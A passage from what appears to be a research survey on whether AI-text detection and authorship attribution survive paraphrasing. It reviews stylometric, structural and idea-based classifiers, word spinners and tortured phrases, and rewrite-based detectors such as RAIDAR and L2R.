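A classifier may still name the author of a reworded text by recognizing its subject, so a correct answer doesn't show that the author's style survived. For example, a newspaper's shipping correspondent writes about ports and freight rates, and an accurate paraphrase will still mention them.

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) use human authors to show how much this can matter. They took blog posts, work emails and news articles from before generative AI and had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite them for clarity and professionalism. The 25 journalists each covered a fixed beat, while the 50 bloggers wrote about whatever they liked. They then used two programs to identify the author. One counts short strings of letters and words. The other, LUAR, is a neural network that turns writing into a vector and finds the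 author with the most similar average vector.

| Writers | Guessing | LUAR, original | LUAR, rewritten | Counts, original | Counts, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloggers | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% | 81.0% | 42.5% |
| Email users | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% | 93.8% | 65.1% |
| Journalists | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 91.0% | 81.0% |

Rewriting cut LUAR's accuracy by 66.5 points for the bloggers and by a statistically insignificant one point for the journalists. A test on journalists alone might have led an experimenter to conclude that personal style easily survives an AI rewrite. Malik and Awan attribute the difference to topic, since the journalists could still be identified by the subjects they covered. Two other results support this explanation by showing that the journalists' style had weakened too. The counting program lost 10 points on the journalists, and accuracy also fell substantially in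 a test that used only function words such as "of" and "but", which carry little information about topic.

LUAR may have detected both the topic of the rewritten articles and how a journalist had ordered the material. In a separate check, Malik and Awan shuffled the words in a set of texts, which kept every topic word, and LUAR's accuracy fell from 71% to 21%. It therefore depends on more than topic words.

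Both programs in the blog test learned the bloggers' habits from original posts only, so the 15% score doesn't show how much of the bloggers' style was left after rewriting. The same limitation affects a second finding. With 20 bloggers, LUAR named the right one every time when it could pool eight original posts, but levelled off at about 50% with rewritten ones. Malik and Awan conclude that collecting more messages does not recover a lost identity. However, if rewriting moves one blogger's posts toward another's usual style, a program trained only on originals will repeat the same mistake on every post, and more posts will only reinforce it. A program trained on rewritten posts might keep improving, as the theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues predicts for the best possible classifier.

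Comparisons between language models have some protection against this problem. Sun and colleagues and Modarres and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, so no model had a beat of its own. Modarres and colleagues also checked what happens when the influence of the prompt is removed. They averaged the semantic vectors of all eight answers to a prompt and subtracted that average from each one. Accuracy on the original answers rose from 66.0% to 83.8%, and after both treatments it rose from 41.9% to 59.4%. The subject of the prompt had been hiding the differences between models, not creating them. (This works only as a diagnostic, because it needs all eight models' answers to the same prompt.)

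Responses to the same prompt can still differ in content. Asked how to cope with loneliness, GPT-4o gave eleven suggestions with an explanation of each, while Claude gave seven headings with short bullet points. A paraphraser keeps the eleven suggestions, and a classifier can learn which model tends to give that many. The number of suggestions is clearly not a matter of wording, though whether it counts as style or content depends partly on how those terms are defined.

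Modarres and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much such choices matter. They tested a classifier on a prompt set containing five kinds of task, after training it on their other prompt sets. On unaltered answers, the classifier named the right model for 95% of the answers that gave arguments or advice, 88% of the creative writing and 85% of the explanations. But it was right for only 36% of the answers in which the models reworded a passage and 39% of those in which they combined a set of notes. In those two tasks the prompt supplied the content, and the models were much harder to identify even though the wording was still their own. Such tasks also restrict wording and structure, and may have resembled the training prompts less, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of content alone. Still, content seems to account for a large part of what identifies a model.

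Argument structure may also help identify the source model after rewriting. *Show Me How You Reason and I'll Tell You Who You Are* (Kikteva, Romazanov and colleagues, 2026) used software to find the arguments in a text and map how they connect, then trained a neural network to identify the source model from these maps. After paraphrasing or translation into another language and back, the network outperformed Longformer, a standard classifier that works from the text itself, by up to 27 percentage points. On text from model versions that were not in the training data, it outperformed Longformer by 19 points.

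A paraphraser usually keeps the order of an argument, so this result makes sense. Li and colleagues use a similar idea in their four-way classifier, which uses a text's rhetorical structure to identify the original writer and its individual phrases to identify the editor. But the 27 points measure the gap between two classifiers, not how much signal survives paraphrasing. If Longformer was trained only on original text, retraining it on paraphrases might close much of the gap.

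### Why telling models apart is not the same as detecting AI

Even if a classifier can identify which model wrote each text, a detector may be unable to tell the same texts from human writing. Suppose the only clue is a phrase that Model A uses in 90% of its answers, Model B in 10%, and people in 50%. The total variation distance (TV) between the two models is 0.8, and the best classifier can tell them apart 90% of the time. But in an equal mixture of A's and B's answers, the phrase appears 50% of the time, exactly as in human writing, so a detector can do no better than chance at telling AI text from human text.

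Attribution results give some evidence about how far AI text is from human writing, though less than the headline accuracies suggest. Two models that are 0.8 apart in TV can't both be closer than 0.4 to the same human distribution, because the distance between the two models can't exceed the sum of their distances to human writing. After paraphrasing, the average TV between the five chat models was at least 0.89, so they must be at least 0.45 away from human answers to those prompts on average, whatever those answers look like. The best classifier that knew which of the five models to look for would therefore be right at least 72% of the time on average, but this bound doesn't apply to a detector that doesn't know which model to look for.

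Detection can also succeed where attribution fails. Ko and colleagues' benchmark includes human texts, so they could train Sun and colleagues' classifier for both tasks. With new kinds of text and new model versions, it named the right model family only 65.3% of the time, but it separated AI from human text with an AUROC of 0.992. New versions of Claude or GPT may write too differently from their predecessors for the classifier to recognise the family, while their text is still easy to tell from human writing. None of these texts had been paraphrased, and neither Sun and colleagues nor Modarres and colleagues included human answers.

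## Which features of AI writing survive rewording

A classifier's accuracy after rewording shows that some evidence of authorship remains, but it rarely shows which features provide that evidence. Researchers can find out by measuring specific features before and after rewording. These range from single words, which every paraphraser changes, to ideas, which a faithful paraphrase keeps. Measurable style and document structure fall in between.

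### Word choice

Unlike most trained classifiers, people can explain why they judged a text to be AI-written. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had their expert readers highlight suspicious passages and write a paragraph about every decision. The experts read 300 articles in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The researchers paraphrased the AI articles in one batch and humanized them in another, but never altered the human articles. The table gives the share of AI articles that readers and detectors identified in four of the batches.

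| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Average expert | 93% | 95% | 79% | 74% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 57% | 87% | 23% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60% | 73% | 7% |

Each batch contained different articles, only 30 of them written by AI, so a gap of a few points means little. But the two likelihood-based detectors did about 40 points worse on the paraphrased articles, while the experts did no worse.

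The experts most often cited "AI vocabulary", such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "significantly". Close behind were formulaic sentences, document structure (for example, a vague and optimistic conclusion) and a lack of originality. Because the experts could use these other cues, their success doesn't prove that the vocabulary survived paraphrasing. One expert relied on AI vocabulary more than the rest and was the only one to do worse on the paraphrased articles than on GPT-4o's unaltered ones, catching 26 of 30 instead of 29. The same expert caught 24 of the 30 articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and wrongly flagged nine human articles in that batch, apparently because Claude overuses different words. These numbers are small, but they suggest that word cues are easily lost and vary from model to model.

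A description of the cues is also not enough for a model to apply them reliably. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer compiled the experts' explanations into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o, which identified all 30 paraphrased articles as AI-written but only one of the 30 humanized ones.

A language model that rewords a text adds words it tends to overuse. In human texts that Shan and colleagues had language models edit, "consequently" was about 21 times as common as in ordinary human writing and "additionally" six times as common, while "hence" almost disappeared. Once the human and AI texts have both gone through the tool, such words are weak evidence of who wrote the source, like Tool B's phrase in the earlier example.

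### Measurable style

Of the 14 stylometric features that Shan and colleagues measured, two separated AI-generated from human text most consistently across eight language models and five kinds of writing. One is lexical diversity,

V / N

where N is the number of words in the text and V is the number of different words. The other is entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its words:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

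where p(w) is the share of the text that consists of the word w, and the sum runs over all the different words.

The passage "The dog saw the cat. The cat ran." has eight words if we ignore the full stops, which Shan and colleagues count as tokens. Five of the words are different, so its lexical diversity is 5/8, or 0.625. "The" makes up 3/8 of the passage, "cat" 2/8 and the other three words 1/8 each, which gives an entropy of 2.16 bits. A paraphraser might turn this into "The dog saw a cat. It ran off." All eight words are then different, so lexical diversity rises to 1 and entropy to 3 bits, the maximum for eight words.

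Shan and colleagues compared about 5,000 human texts (Wikipedia articles, how-to guides, research abstracts, and answers and stories from Reddit) with about 40,000 generated ones. The generated texts averaged two standard deviations higher in lexical diversity and one standard deviation higher in entropy, meaning they were less repetitive than the human texts. Length explains little of this, because lexical diversity was still the most useful feature for telling the two apart among texts of similar length. The pattern is weaker in some newer models. With all 14 features, the same kind of classifier reached 82% accuracy on text from Gemini 3 Flash and 79% on text from GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 92% on the main collection.

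The researchers then had three of the models edit human texts from the same five sources, following 31 instructions and producing 273,420 edited versions. Lexical diversity rose only slightly and entropy fell, with effect sizes of +0.24 and −0.28 (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes). Both features should have risen if AI editing gave human writing the style of generated text.

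Shortening probably accounts for part of this. A text of N words can't have an entropy above log₂ N, so cutting words tends to lower entropy even as it removes repetition. If an editor shortens the example about the dog and the cat to "The cat ran away", lexical diversity rises from 0.625 to 1, but entropy falls from 2.16 bits to 2. The results for different instructions fit this explanation. Requests to be concise raised diversity (+0.80) and lowered entropy (−0.61), whereas requests to add detail raised entropy (+0.47) and hardly changed diversity (+0.07). Requests to paraphrase raised diversity (+0.62), lowered entropy (−0.10) and also made the texts shorter. Shan and colleagues' length checks apply to the comparison of human with generated text, so it isn't clear how much entropy would have fallen if the edited texts had kept their length.

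Shan and colleagues name a third feature, lexical density, as the strongest sign of editing. It is the share of words in a text that are content words rather than function words such as "the" and "of". They report a very large overall fall, with an effect size of −3.10, but this is hard to reconcile with their results for the eight types of instruction, which range from −0.01 to +0.45. Until the discrepancy is explained, this result is best left aside.

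A classifier using the 14 features separated edited human text from generated text with an AUROC of 0.98, but edited human text from unedited human text with an AUROC of only 0.80. The classifier that Shan and colleagues trained to recognise generated text flagged 27% of the human texts in which a language model had changed at least 80% of the words. By these measures, human writing keeps much of its style even when a language model has replaced most of its wording.

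Shan and colleagues edited only human text, so their results cover half of the rewriting test. If AI text also keeps its style when a model rewords it, the two rewritten groups should be easy to separate. But a model that lowers the entropy of human text might lower that of AI text even more. The effect sizes don't show which happens, because they measure each change against how much the changes vary, not against the gap between human and AI writing. The best indirect evidence comes from source attribution, where stylometric features kept most of their accuracy after paraphrasing.

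In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram often classify base-model text as human. The style that detectors recognise may therefore come from instruction tuning, the assistant training that base models lack, rather than from machine generation in general.

### Document structure

A sentence-by-sentence paraphraser can change every phrase in a story without changing its plot, flashbacks or ending. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tested whether these narrative choices are enough to recognise AI fiction. They did this partly because surface habits change quickly. GPT-5.4, for example, uses far fewer em dashes than earlier versions.

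Researchers took 10,272 published short stories, had a language model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words. A language model then answered 304 multiple-choice questions about every story, such as how explicitly it states its themes or how often it jumps in time. The answers served as features for a classifier built from decision trees.

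The classifier had a macro-F1 of 93.2 without the 47 questions about style and 85.8 with only those questions. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for human and AI texts, so the larger group doesn't dominate the result. On unedited stories, a classifier that only counted words scored 99.7, so structure is useful mainly if it persists through edits that change the wording.

Many of the differences have little to do with phrasing. The narrator explains the theme in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones. Subplots are absent from 79% of the AI stories and 57% of the human ones, and only 7% of the AI stories address the reader directly, compared with 28% of the human ones. Other features are closer to style. Bodily sensations are the main way of conveying emotion in 81% of the AI stories and 38% of the human ones, and a rewrite that changed "her chest tightened" to "she was afraid"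 would remove that clue. The score of 93.2 therefore depends partly on features that rewording could change.

To test this, the team had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories, rewriting only passages with typical faults of AI prose, such as clichés, purple prose and redundant explanation. The structural classifier's macro-F1 fell from 95.5 to 93.9. The drop is small, but the edits were also mild, since they targeted only selected passages and one model made them all.

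Madler (2026), in *SlopShape*, repeated the study on company blogs with a larger rewording test. The study used 2,250 human posts from 268 company websites, all from before ChatGPT. The five models that wrote the AI stories also wrote 11,250 matching posts from briefs based on the human ones. A language model scored every post on 176 structural and 27 stylistic features. Madler tested the classifiers on companies absent from the training data, so they couldn't succeed by learning a company's habits.

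The typical AI post in this collection states its thesis before the first section, presents its subject as the modern answer to an outdated way of working, and restates the thesis at the end. Ending with a restatement was 65 percentage points more common in AI posts than in human ones. Nine such features were enough to classify posts with a macro-F1 of 90.1.

For the rewording test, each model reworded its own posts in the test set, 1,450 in all, with instructions to keep every claim, fact and link. In a check of all the pairs, 98.2% of the rewrites had kept every claim. Madler did not retrain the classifiers.

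| Features | Macro-F1, original | Macro-F1, reworded | AI posts missed, original | AI posts missed, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 97.0 | 96.1 | 9 | 18 |
| Style | 88.1 | 87.1 | 8 | 19 |
| All | 98.0 | 97.3 | 3 | 10 |

The structural classifier missed twice as many reworded posts, but still only 1.2% of them. It also wrongly flagged 20 of the 290 human posts in the test set (7%). Ignoring sampling error, these two error rates imply that the total variation distance between the reworded AI posts and the human originals is at least 0.92, so a great deal of evidence survived this rewording.

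The style row suggests that the test may not have been very demanding. If the rewording had removed the style of AI prose, a classifier that uses only style should have lost more than one point. Each model reworded its own posts, so it may have replaced its habitual phrases with others it also uses often. The classifier's threshold could also explain the small loss. Of its 101 errors on the original posts, 93 were human posts that it labelled as AI, almost a third of all the human posts. A classifier that labels posts as AI so readily can still catch nearly all the AI posts even if their scores have moved well toward the human range. The one-point loss is therefore weak evidence that style survived or that the rewording was mild.

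Madler calls the rewording substantial because 73% of the 13-word sequences in an average post no longer appeared word for word. But a single changed word breaks every 13-word sequence that contains it, so changing one word in ten at random would break about 75% of the sequences. Edits usually come in clusters, so the models probably changed more than a tenth of the words, but the figure doesn't show how many more.

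The results for the individual models are more reassuring.

| Model | 13-word sequences that survived | Structural macro-F1 after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.3% | 95.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14.1% | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 96.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.9% | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5% | 95.3 |

Gemini left almost no 13-word sequence intact. If its changes were spread at random, it would have had to change more than a third of the words to do this. Its posts were still about as easy to recognise as those of DeepSeek and Claude, which kept around half of their 13-word sequences. If heavier rewording weakened the structural signal, Gemini's score should have been the lowest. This comparison is better evidence that structure survives rewording than the average over all five models is.

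Madler also argues that structure and style are separate signals, because the structural classifier made 29 errors on the original posts and the style classifier made 101, but both misjudged only nine of the same posts. If the errors were unrelated, though, one would expect fewer than two shared errors among the 1,740 posts. The larger overlap suggests that posts that are hard to judge by structure also tend to be hard to judge by style. The two kinds of feature probably share some information, although each adds something of its own.

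Neither study reworded any human texts, so neither made the central comparison of the rewriting test. The classifier is less likely than most detectors to have merely recognised the rewriter, because it learned from unedited posts and its features mostly concern what a post does and in what order. The larger uncertainty is what caused the structural differences. The companies' writers knew their business, customers and products, while the models had only a brief. Some of what looks like AI structure may come from the models' lack of information, and rewording would not remove that structure either. Madler, who runs a company that sells tools for visibility in AI search, didn't test commercial paraphrasers or humanizers.

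### Ideas

Rewording should affect the ideas in a text least. *IdeaLens* defines ideas as what the author decided to say, including claims, events and organisation. To study ideas apart from prose, the researchers had language models reduce a million web documents to outlines. Each outline item gives a passage's role, such as "evidence" or "rebuttal", and a short description of its content. One of these models then paraphrased the outlines until less than 1% of their five-word sequences matched the source documents. The researchers trained a classifier on the paraphrased outlines, using Pangram's labels for the full documents.

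They ran Pangram 4, a newer version of that detector, on 1,000 documents from the test set. It labelled 98.7% of the text in the human documents as human, but only 8.5% of the text in their outlines and 0.3% in the paraphrased outlines. The low figures are correct as judgements about prose, because a language model wrote all the outlines. Pangram 4 still tended to give outlines of AI documents higher scores than outlines of human ones, with an AUROC of 0.733. The idea classifier reached 0.995 on the same paraphrased outlines.

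The 0.995 measures agreement with an earlier version of Pangram, since nobody knows for certain who wrote the web pages. This is probably a minor problem, because the researchers kept only documents that Pangram judged entirely human or entirely AI, and it seldom errs on such texts. A more serious possibility is that the idea classifier learned which subjects people tend to use AI for. The researchers tested this by having GPT-5.6 models write new documents from increasingly detailed plans. When the plan gave only the topic of a human document, the classifier flagged 94.9% of the results as AI. When the plan contained a full outline of the human document, it flagged 6.8%. The topics were the same in both cases, so topic alone can't explain the difference. Plans taken from AI documents led to flag rates above 96% at every level of detail. Pangram 4, which judges prose, flagged 92.4% of the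 documents written from full human outlines.

Almost all of the signal was in the content of the outline items. Shuffling the items or removing their role labels left the AUROC at 0.993, while the role labels alone, in their original order, gave only 0.601. Arrangement was very revealing in the blog study, but many of the features that Madler counts as structure, such as a contrast between old and new ways of working, would appear as content in an outline, and a shuffled outline still includes a conclusion that repeats the thesis. The human and AI posts in the blog study also came from matching briefs, which removes many differences in subject and makes arrangement more important for telling them apart. In both studies, the evidence does not depend on the original phrasing, though they separate structure from content differently.

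The researchers also looked for what led the classifier to score an idea as human or AI. Ideas scored as human tended to contain details that affect the author's point. A camera review, for example, mentioned that a hatch is inaccessible when the camera is on a tripod. Ideas scored as AI tended to contain details that would fit any similar product, such as a speaker's "premium audio fidelity". They also tended to make claims that went beyond the evidence and to leave out costs and drawbacks. Paraphrasing a review doesn't require adding specific details like the inaccessible hatch, so this vagueness should survive most rewording.

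An outline may still carry traces of the original prose, because the model that writes it has read that prose and might describe vague writing in vague terms. A useful check is to rewrite full documents and then extract their outlines. In a collection of student essays, the idea classifier flagged 2.6% of the human essays that a language model had rewritten and 77.6% of the AI essays that DIPPER had paraphrased. Pangram 4, which detects AI prose, flagged 94.3% and 95.1% of the same two groups. The idea classifier's results therefore gave a great deal of information about who wrote the source, while Pangram 4's gave almost none. This is close to the rewriting test's central comparison, except that the two groups went through different rewriters. The researchers suspect that DIPPER also changed some of the content, which may be why the idea classifier missed more than a fifth of the AI essays.

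Ideas can also become less reliable for identifying AI text as new models are released. The classifier detected between 51% and 79% of stories from four models released after its training data was collected, compared with 97% for the older models in the fiction study. Pangram 4 showed no such drop. The classifier's verdict on a borderline document can also depend on which outline is extracted from it. When the researchers extracted five outlines from each document, the verdict stayed the same for 94% of randomly chosen documents, but for only about half of those near the threshold.

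In the most thorough rewording, 17 computer science students and faculty members wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated ones, without seeing the originals. The idea classifier, given outlines of the new stories, flagged 68% of them as AI (95% confidence interval 54% to 79%), while Pangram 4 flagged 8%. When given the full stories instead, the idea classifier flagged only 6%, possibly because the full text contains more details that the writers had added. The 16 stories it missed in outline form mostly followed the original outlines but added new events or details about the setting, and 12 of them had elements of fantasy or speculative fiction.

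## Marks that the rewriting tool itself leaves

A rewriting tool chooses new words in patterns that a classifier can learn. Paraphrasing can therefore remove evidence of the first author while adding evidence of the paraphraser, as Tool B did in the earlier example. The added evidence is easiest to see when the tool rewrites human text, because anything machine-like in the output must then come from the tool.

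### Word spinners and tortured phrases

The older word spinners mostly replace words with synonyms. In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021) tested two commercial spinners, SpinBot and SpinnerChief, on paragraphs from research preprints, Wikipedia and graduation theses by students still learning English. In one preprint, SpinBot turned "quantum field theory based on operator algebras" into "quantum field hypothesis dependent on administrator algebras".

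The researchers trained classifiers on about 200,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, roughly half of them rewritten by SpinBot. The best classifier, Longformer, correctly labelled 99.7% of the test paragraphs as original or rewritten when the rewritten ones came from SpinBot, but only 71.6% when they came from SpinnerChief. None of the training examples came from SpinnerChief, so the classifier had probably learned to recognize SpinBot's own substitutions more than any general sign of rewriting.

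More rewriting made detection easier. Longformer was right about 70% of the time when SpinnerChief replaced 12.6% of the words on average, and about 73% when it replaced 19.4%. But spinning made copying harder for plagiarism checkers to detect, because they look for matching text. Turnitin's checker matched 98.7% of the text in documents made from copied Wikipedia paragraphs, but only 30.2% after SpinBot reworded them.

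Human readers were less accurate than Longformer. In an earlier survey by the same group, 73 people judged whether SpinBot had paraphrased passages and were right 78.4% of the time on average. For SpinnerChief, 32 people, recruited mainly from researchers who study academic integrity, averaged 65.6%. Six of the ten passages they saw were spun, so a reader who answered "spun" every time would have scored 60%.

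Similar wording had already entered published research. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, collected odd substitutes for established scientific terms, including:

- "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence
- "arbitrary timberland" for random forest, a machine-learning method
- "flag to clamor" for signal to noise

When they entered the established terms into SpinBot, it produced the tortured versions. They suspect that some authors padded their manuscripts with other people's text after running it through a spinner, though machine translation could produce similar phrases. One published paper expanded CNN, which stood for "convolutional neural network" in its source, as "Cable News Network".

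Cabanac and colleagues also used an OpenAI detector trained to recognise text from GPT-2. It gave two genuine abstracts machine-authorship scores of 0.02% and 0.22%, and gave their mangled versions in a later paper 59% and 97%. The researchers had picked that paper because it looked suspicious, so these scores don't show how often spinning has this effect. In a small but fairer control experiment, they used Google Translate to turn 50 abstracts from mathematics journals into Chinese and back. One original scored above 50%, compared with 14 of the translated versions, although the same people had written the content of both.

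A likelihood-based detector would be more likely to misclassify such clumsy wording as human writing, but the GPT-2 detector is a trained classifier and can learn to treat other features as signs of machine writing.

Tortured phrases are unusually specific marks, and integrity researchers use them to screen the literature. The Problematic Paper Screener searches for papers that contain known phrases, and a person then checks each result because a paper may quote the phrases for good reason. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) does so, and predicts that the screener will flag it. Finding new phrases automatically is harder. The best method in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) found 87% of them, but about four in ten of the phrases it flagged were legitimate. Even a confirmed tortured phrase is evidence only that a tool reworded the text, since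 a spinner would change "random forest" in the same way whether a person or a language model had written it.

### Repeated paraphrasing by language models

Language models seldom write anything as odd as "arbitrary timberland". When a model paraphrases a text, it leaves its usual style in the text, and a classifier that can recognize this style may identify the paraphraser as the author.

Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) tested this over several rounds of paraphrasing in *A Ship of Theseus*. They used seven collections of English text, from news and scientific abstracts to Reddit stories and Yelp reviews. Each collection had seven "authors", with people counted as one and the other six being language models that had continued the human texts from their first 30 words. The researchers trained classifiers on half of the material to identify the author. They then paraphrased the other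 half three times in a row with each of four tools: ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2, DIPPER, and Pegasus, which rewrites one sentence at a time.

The table gives the macro-F1 of the best classifier, a fine-tuned BERT language model, when the first author counts as the correct answer. Guessing would score about 0.14.

| Paraphraser | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
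| PaLM 2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| DIPPER | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Pegasus | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Most of the loss came in the first round. Countable features of style also changed mostly in the first round, while a measure of content changed much less. This makes sense if the first round brings the text close to the paraphraser's style, because the second round has less to change.

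The classifier's mistakes support this explanation. It mostly attributed ChatGPT's paraphrases to ChatGPT and PaLM 2's to PaLM 2. Its errors on DIPPER's output were spread more evenly across the seven candidates, probably because DIPPER was not one of them.

Tripto and colleagues then rescored the same classifier, counting the paraphraser as the correct author. After one round of paraphrasing by ChatGPT, its F1 was 6.9% lower than on the originals, instead of 57.1% lower. But this rule makes "ChatGPT" the correct answer for every text ChatGPT paraphrased, so a classifier can score well by recognising ChatGPT's style, even if traces of the first author remain.

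Traces of the original author may well have remained, because the detector was trained only on original texts and was not retrained to find them after paraphrasing. On other models and texts, Sun and colleagues' retrained classifier still identified the source of 91.4% of paraphrased answers, although surviving formatting probably helped. The paraphraser's style may have hidden more of the original author's signal than it destroyed.

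Tripto and colleagues also tested the simpler task of telling human text from AI text on two of the collections. A fine-tuned BERT scored 0.97 on the original news texts and 0.96 on the original Reddit answers. The table shows its scores after ChatGPT had paraphrased the texts, under two rules for what counts as AI.

| Text | Label follows the source's author | Label follows the paraphraser |
|---|---|---|
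| News | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Reddit answers | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The classifier still mostly attributed the paraphrased news to whoever had written the source, but it mostly attributed the paraphrased Reddit answers to ChatGPT. Tripto and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing changes formal writing less because its style already varies little between authors. Averaging the results for both kinds of text would have hidden this difference.

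Whether a paraphrase belongs to the original author or to the paraphraser is partly a question of definition, and researchers have designed experiments around opposite answers. Some call a detector weak when it misses paraphrased AI text, which assumes that the author stays the same. Others create "AI text" for their data sets by having a model paraphrase human writing, which assumes that the author changes. Tripto and colleagues argue that the answer should depend on the purpose. For a scientific article, where the ideas matter most, the person who had them remains the author. For AI detection, which examines the wording, they think a substantial paraphrase should count as the paraphraser's.

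One of their arguments is doubtful. They cite the idea–expression dichotomy to argue that authorship stays with whoever had the ideas, but under that principle copyright protects only the expression, and anyone may use the ideas. Their broader point doesn't depend on this argument.

### Three rounds with Mistral

Rewriting AI text repeatedly to make it sound human doesn't always lower detection by much. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had Mistral-7B, a small open model, rewrite AI texts three times for this purpose. Most of the AI texts in their collection came from BLOOMZ, an older model. A RoBERTa classifier flagged all the samples as AI before rewriting and 95% afterwards.

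The rewriting also made the AI texts less like human writing on one measure of style. Verb diversity, the number of different verbs divided by the total number of verbs, rose from 0.766 to 0.924, while human texts averaged 0.572.

The paraphrase preserved only 13.1% of the events in the texts, so it was not faithful. Creanga and Dinu count each verb as an event, which overstates the loss, since replacing "analyze" with "examine" counts as removing one event and adding another. But the average number of verbs also fell from about 50 to 18, so much of the content probably disappeared.

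The shortening may explain much of the rise in verb diversity. A text with 50 verbs, in which 26 different verbs occur once and 12 occur twice, has a verb diversity of 38/50, or 0.76. If 18 of the 50 were selected at random, the average diversity would rise to about 0.92 with no change in vocabulary, because both occurrences of a repeated verb would rarely be selected. If all the repetition came from one very common verb, the average would rise only to about 0.80. Comparing texts of equal length would show how much of the increase is due to Mistral's word choice.

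Creanga and Dinu conclude that rewriting made the texts easier to detect, but their classifier's average score fell from 0.9999 to 0.949. The classifier flagged 95% of the rewritten AI texts, but at the same threshold it also flagged 76.3% of formal human texts. These rates imply a total variation distance of at least 0.19 between the two sets of texts, ignoring sampling error.

The study gives some indirect evidence that Mistral left marks of its own. The classifier also flagged every text that Mistral wrote from scratch in a neutral style, so the rewriting may only have replaced BLOOMZ's detectable style with Mistral's. Having Mistral rewrite human texts as well would have tested this directly.

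### Detectors that use rewriting

Some detectors rewrite a text themselves and use the amount of change as the signal. In an early example, *Beat LLMs at Their Own Game*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues had ChatGPT revise the text under examination. These detectors judge the text as they received it, whereas the rewriting test changes the text before the detector receives it, to see whether detection still works.

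The idea relies on the same tendency that complicated ARB, where models changed human texts more than their own. Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024), in *RAIDAR*, turned this tendency into a detector with three steps:

1. Ask a language model to rewrite or polish the text.
2. Measure the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn the text into its rewrite, and convert it into a similarity score.
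3. Give the score to a simple classifier that has learned from labelled examples which values are typical of human and AI text.

The score is

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

so 1 means that the model changed nothing. Mao and colleagues illustrate the method with two reviews of a burger restaurant, which GPT-3.5 had to make more concise. The arithmetic is simpler if we count words instead of characters. The AI review has 19 words. GPT-3.5 dropped "the", "slightly" and "undeniably", changed "restaurant" to "place" and shortened "you will" to "you'll". That takes six word edits, so the similarity is 1 − 6/19, or 0.68. The human review has 30 words and begins "Ok yeah, the service can be a little high falutin'", which GPT-3.5 reduced to "Despite the pretentious service". The whole rewrite takes 19 edits, for a similarity of 0.37. A threshold of 0.5 would classify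 both reviews correctly.

Mao and colleagues argue that the difference arises because a language model assigns high probability to machine-written text, rates it as good writing and so changes little. RAIDAR needs only the model's output, so it also works with commercial models that don't provide word probabilities.

Its results varied widely by type of text. The F1 score was 95.4 for code, 87.8 for Yelp reviews and 81.9 for scientific abstracts, but only 60.3 for news, 62.9 for creative writing and 64.8 for student essays. The last three scores are higher than those of most other detectors in the study, but they are still poor, since labelling every text as AI gives an F1 of 66.7 when human and AI texts are equally common.

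Later tests show that results depend heavily on the setup. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026), the report on a detection contest, used a version of RAIDAR as its baseline. Its F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 depending on how the organisers set the threshold. Creanga and Dinu used T5, an older model, as the rewriter and got an AUROC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

*A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) extends the idea to source attribution. Several models rewrite the text, and the one that changes it least is treated as the likely author. In the contest, this approach had an F1 below 0.09 with six candidate models, while random guessing would score about 0.17 if the models were equally common. This is probably because some models make few changes to any text, so they are often picked regardless of which model wrote it.

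Rewriting is also slow. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) applied RAIDAR to French articles from an AI-driven influence campaign. Rewriting two collections seven times with each of three models took about 400 hours of GPU time.

### RAIDAR on reworded text, and its successors

Mao and colleagues tested the RAIDAR detector on abstracts that GPT-3.5 had worded to escape it, and its F1 fell from 81.9 to between 44 and 51. After training on AI text from two kinds of prompt, RAIDAR scored 92 to 93 on abstracts from a third kind of prompt meant to escape it. The evasive wording had therefore changed the signal more than it had removed it. But the human abstracts were not reworded, so part of the recovery may come from recognising how reworded text responds to another rewrite.

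Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Rewrite*, used a method called L2R to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to change human texts heavily and leave AI texts alone. Edit distance can't guide this training directly because it changes in jumps, so L2R uses the probability that the model assigns to an exact copy of the input. Training raises this probability for AI texts and lowers it for human ones, and stops adjusting it for a text once it is on the correct side of a threshold. Without that limit, the model could learn to produce long, useless rewrites of everything.

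Training raised the average AUROC from 0.797 to 0.901 across 21 kinds of text. The table shows the results after GPT-3.5 reworded the AI texts to defeat detectors of this type.

| Detector | AI text as collected | AI text reworded |
|---|---|---|
| L2R | 0.901 | 0.893 |
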